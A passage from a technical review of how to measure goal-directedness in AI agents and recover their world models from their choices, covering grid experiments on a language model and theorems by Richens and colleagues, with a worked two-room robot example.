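
### Moves that make sense on the model's own map

A model may also make poor moves because it misunderstands its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids (7 × 7) and 78.7% on the largest (15 × 15). In one variant, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's suboptimal moves went towards the key.

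Arghal and colleagues then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before it started reasoning. The reconstructions were about 70–75% accurate and usually put the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many errors come from the model's inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

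Some of these matches could be coincidence, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstruction did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to using a single best guess for each position. Allowing several candidate positions did raise the match, but a looser standard is also easier to meet. When they altered the model's activity to move the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so it is uncertain whether the model uses the information they decoded.

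This experiment follows the formal definitions only in part. It compares the model with an optimal policy but does not calculate MEG. Calculating MEG would be practical, because the largest grid has only 225 squares and MacDermott and colleagues' formula also works with a sample of recorded runs, provided the experimenter can simulate the environment.

### Changing what the model's actions depend on

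Other experiments intervene on a model directly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes 396 cases in which researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. On average, the model gave a probability of 60–67% to the action that matched the transplanted reasoning, depending on how much of it they used, and 13–17% to the action it had originally chosen. The reasoning text therefore influences the action, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model adapts to the consequences of its actions.

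*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) comes closer to Kenton and colleagues' definition. Its tests change the fact that should decide an action and check that the action changes too. They then change irrelevant details and check that the action stays the same. The paper does not claim that the models are agents.

Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments already include part of the full test. When they swapped the start and the goal, the model performed about as well as before, so it must have changed its moves to match the new positions. They did not cut the link between its moves and their effects. An experimenter could tell the model that its moves no longer affect where it ends up, then put the goal somewhere else. If the model still turned towards the goal, it would be responding to the goal's location, but not because its moves could help it get there.

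## Recovering an agent's model of the world from its choices

An agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense changes its policy when the effects of its actions change. To choose a good new policy, it needs information about those effects. Several theorems, most from Google DeepMind, make this precise by showing that if an agent does well enough in enough different situations, an observer can calculate from its choices how its world behaves.

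### Changing the world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) is about an agent that makes one decision in a world described by a causal graph. An observer alters the world, for example by fixing a variable or swapping its two values, and sees how the agent's policy changes. An alteration can also be a random mixture, such as moving the charger on some days and leaving it in place on others. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the best policies for all such alterations determine the graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the agent's utility.

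Suppose the two-room robot sees nothing, picks a room and earns a point if the charger is there. The charger is on the left with probability p = 0.8, which the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the robot that, with probability q, someone will put the charger on the right. The charger is then on the left with probability (1 − q)p, and the best policy is to go left as long as this is above one half. The robot switches to going right at q = 0.375, so the observer can calculate that p = 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. To find out whether the lamp influences the charger, the observer repeats the experiment with the lamp forced on in one room and then in the other, and checks whether the switching point moves.

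A robot with some regret gives a less precise estimate of p. If it may earn up to 0.1 points less than the best policy, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, so the estimate would lie between 0.73 and 0.89. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the method can miss weak arrows in the graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. They tested the method on 1,000 random worlds, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables.

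The theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects its utility by changing the environment. It therefore covers classification and forecasting, but not controlling a robot that moves around. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, extends the result to the excluded tasks.

### Goals of depth n

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the world fixed and varies the goal. The world has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent always sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy that takes the history and a goal as inputs.

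The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of these, and its depth is the length of the list. For example, "eventually cross from the left room, and be in the right room at the next step" has depth 2. A compound goal consists of several lists, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. Its depth is the length of its longest list. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every compound goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

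Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate of P with

```
| estimate − P |  ≤  √( 2 · P · (1 − P) / ( (n − 1) · (1 − δ) ) )
```

For P = 0.5, the bound has these values:

| Failure rate | Depth 21 | Depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.017 |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

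The entry of 0.5 is uninformative, because every possible estimate is within 0.5 of the truth. But at a depth of 2,001, even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must have a fairly accurate model. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error is a third of P at depth 2,001 and more than three times P at depth 21. An agent can therefore be competent at fairly long tasks and still know little about unlikely accidents.

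Giving an agent new goals also reveals less about its model of the world than changing its environment does. Suppose the lamp and the charger always change rooms together. An agent that knows how the pair behaves can pursue any goal without knowing whether the lamp follows the charger or the reverse. It needs to know which one follows the other only if someone moves one of them by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

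### Where the preference switches

Suppose the robot gets across from the left room 70% of the time, because it sometimes gets stuck in the doorway. To estimate this probability, the observer gives the robot a choice between two goals:

- Stay first, then try crossing from the left room ten times and succeed at most k times.
- Cross first, then try crossing from the left room ten times and succeed more than k times.

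The first action only commits the robot to one of the goals. After that, it can only keep returning to the left room and trying again, so its best choice is the goal that is more likely to be met.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Cross |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Cross |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Stay |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Stay |

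The observer raises k until the robot's first action changes. A perfect robot switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. A robot with a failure rate of one half could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.55 and 0.75. Each try takes two steps in the list of goals and the first action takes one, so ten tries correspond to a depth of 21.

The observer needs only the first action, so the robot doesn't have to carry out the rest. Checking the values of k one at a time takes up to ten queries for ten tries and up to 1,000 for 1,000 tries. Repeatedly halving the range reduces these to four and ten. An environment has one probability for each combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and five actions, that is 2,000 probabilities, or 20,000 queries at ten queries each.

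The total number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a state. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 states and, with five actions, about 52 million queries. Twenty features give about 5.5 × 10^13 queries, which would take more than 1,700 years at 1,000 queries per second. An observer interested in only a few transitions can skip the rest.

Another difficulty is the length of the goals. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that goals written as logical formulas grow exponentially with the number of tries, because the formula lists every possible sequence of successes and failures. Ten tries have 1,024 possible sequences, and 1,000 tries have about 10^301. An English sentence can express the same goal briefly, but only to an agent that understands English.

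Richens and colleagues also give a simpler procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. For the robot, the probability of ten successful crossings in a row is 0.028, of two failures in a row 0.09, and of three 0.027. Given a choice of goals, a perfect robot therefore chooses two failures over ten successes, but ten successes over three failures. Its choice switches between two and three failures, so we take the midpoint, 2.5, and solve P^10 = (1 − P)^2.5, which gives an estimate of 0.72.

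Cifuentes proves that with goals of this kind, and any fixed failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N, where N is the number of tries, while the general bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. The improvement is possible because long runs have tiny probabilities, so a small change in P changes their ratio enormously, and a factor of two in the agent's performance hardly matters. But these tiny probabilities also make it impossible to measure the failure rate by letting the agent try. If P is one half, 1,000 successes in a row have a probability of about 10^−301. An experimenter has to calculate the failure rate instead, which requires already knowing the probabilities.

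### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the simpler procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each record length, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
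|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper queries helped only until they reached the limits of what the agent had learned. The remaining error is about as large as one would expect from the amount of training data. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a true probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03.

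Agents with more training could also handle deeper goals. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was 4%, so an agent that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error. This matches the theorem's scaling, so a low average failure rate was enough in practice, although the theorem assumes a limit on the worst-case rate. The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, which makes their worst-case rate 1 and the bound meaningless.

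The experiment is a weak test of the claim that competent agents must acquire models, because these agents were built to use models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training record and used them to decide which goal was more likely. The experiment does show that the procedure can recover an existing model, since the procedure used only the agents' choices. A better test would use an agent that learned from reward alone, without a built-in model.

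Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version of the theorem for average failure rates that also covers agents that choose at random. With one choice of constants, the average error is at most 1.73/√N plus 1.5 times the average failure rate, plus a term that shrinks like 1/N. An average failure rate of 4% adds 0.06 to the bound however many tries the goals involve, so greater depth can't compensate for a high failure rate, as it can in the original theorem.

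Cifuentes also covers agents that choose randomly, but still requires them to do well on every goal. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two goals achieves at least half the best possible success rate even though its choices reveal nothing. For 1,000 tries, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is 0.022, compared with 0.017 for a deterministic agent.

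### Agents that see only part of the world

The original proof requires an agent to see the complete state of its world, which few real agents can do. Cifuentes shows that the theorem holds without this assumption, provided that the goals still refer to the true states. For example, a robot with a broken sensor could choose between "at most seven successful crossings" and "more than seven", then wander at random until it had made ten tries. It would need knowledge only for the first choice, and could achieve its goal without ever noticing. Wandering is good enough because the goals have no time limit, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals referred to sensor readings instead, and every state gave the same reading, an agent could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

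Nayebi's goals do refer to observations. The agent bets on whether a given series of actions will produce a given reading, such as "if I cross, the sensor will show charge". Bets at even odds reveal only whether the agent's probability is above or below one half, so 60% and 90% look the same. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the robot prefers the bet to a 65% lottery but prefers a 75% lottery to the bet, the estimate is the midpoint, 70%.

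```
average squared error  ≤  2 · (average failure rate)  +  1 / (4K²)
```

With ten evenly spaced lotteries (K = 10) and an average failure rate of 1%, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.15. With 100 lotteries, this bound is still 0.14, because most of it comes from the agent's mistakes.

The same approach shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose the robot's sensor now reads the same after two different histories, but the charger is on the left with probability 75% after one and 25% after the other. A robot that treats the histories alike has to make the same bet after both. That bet is the best choice after one history, but after the other it wins 25% of the time instead of 75%, a shortfall of two thirds. Averaged over the two histories, the robot's failure rate is one third. A lower rate would show that the robot had kept some record of the difference.

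### What it means to contain a model

A policy can determine a probability that the agent doesn't store anywhere. If a table listed the robot's first action for every goal, the number 0.7 would appear nowhere in it, but an observer could still estimate the probability from the entries. Richens and colleagues accept this point, and claim that the policy encodes a model of the world, not that the agent plans with it. An encoded model may be enough to predict what an agent's actions will do. The theorem also implies that a capable network's internal activity contains the information, since that activity determines its choices, but it doesn't show where the information is or how hard it is to decode.

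A more serious objection is that the theorem assumes something close to its conclusion. To choose well between "at most seven successes" and "more than seven", the robot has to know which is more likely, so these goals test its knowledge of probabilities almost directly. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calls such goals unnatural and examines an agent that maximises a single reward. If all environments with S states and A actions are equally likely beforehand, learning the agent's optimal policy gives exactly S × log₂ A bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits. Such a world has 1,900 independent probabilities, and a computer normally uses 64 bits to store just one, so an agent can perform a single task perfectly while knowing very little about its world.

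Richens and colleagues can reply that a general agent should handle simple either-or goals, and that their proof needs only a small set of them. That reply is reasonable for an agent that can follow any clear instruction, but less convincing for a system called general because it does well on many ordinary tasks, which may never depend on whether a probability is 0.6 or 0.7.

The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the very next step, its choices place no limits on any single transition probability, because any choice is optimal when every action has the same effects, whatever those effects are. The usual reply is that agents with long-term goals are the main concern for safety, and the theorem becomes more informative as an agent's goals get deeper.

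*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as showing that general-purpose agents need world models, and trains a language model to simulate agents' environments. The theorem supports this project only indirectly, because if an agent is competent enough for the theorem to apply, its policy already encodes the information in a world model, with or without a separate simulator.

### A test on language models

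*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to connecting the theorem with language models. It proves that an agent competent at using a limited set of actions, such as picking up blocks that have nothing on top of them, encodes a model of those actions. In the paper's experiments, a language model predicted the results of a simulated robot arm's actions. With three blocks and a limit of four simulations, a planner that considered only suitable actions finished the task in five steps on average, while one that considered every action never finished. There were only four runs per method. The experiment shows that a partial model can help with planning, but it doesn't recover the language model's knowledge from its choices.

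A direct test would be practical in a small world. A 5 × 5 grid with slippery floors, four possible moves and at most five outcomes per move has 500 probabilities to recover, which takes about 2,000 queries at ten tries per goal. The experimenter would let several language models explore the grid, measure how well they reach distant squares, and then ask each to choose between goals like the robot's. As a control, the experimenter would also give each model the true probabilities in the prompt. If a model still chose badly, it would have misunderstood the question, and its other choices would be weak evidence of what it had learned.

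No result of such a test could refute the theorem. If an agent met all the assumptions and a recovered probability fell outside the bound, there would be a mistake in the proof or the measurements. The empirical claim that agents acquire more accurate models of their world as they become more capable could be false. It would be evidence against this claim if models that passed the control condition and were much better than others at reaching distant squares yielded no more accurate probabilities than the others did.

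Outside a test world, nobody knows the true probabilities, so the recovered ones can't be checked against them. The procedure also returns a number for any agent, even one that always takes the same action. An observer can still check whether the recovered probabilities for each move add up to about one and whether the agent's preference switches only once as k rises. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent pursues its goals well by the standard of its own beliefs, the procedure recovers those beliefs, even if they are wrong. The recovered probabilities should then predict the agent's choices between goals that the observer didn't use to recover them. If they don't, they summarise a few of the agent's choices and are not a model that guides its behaviour.
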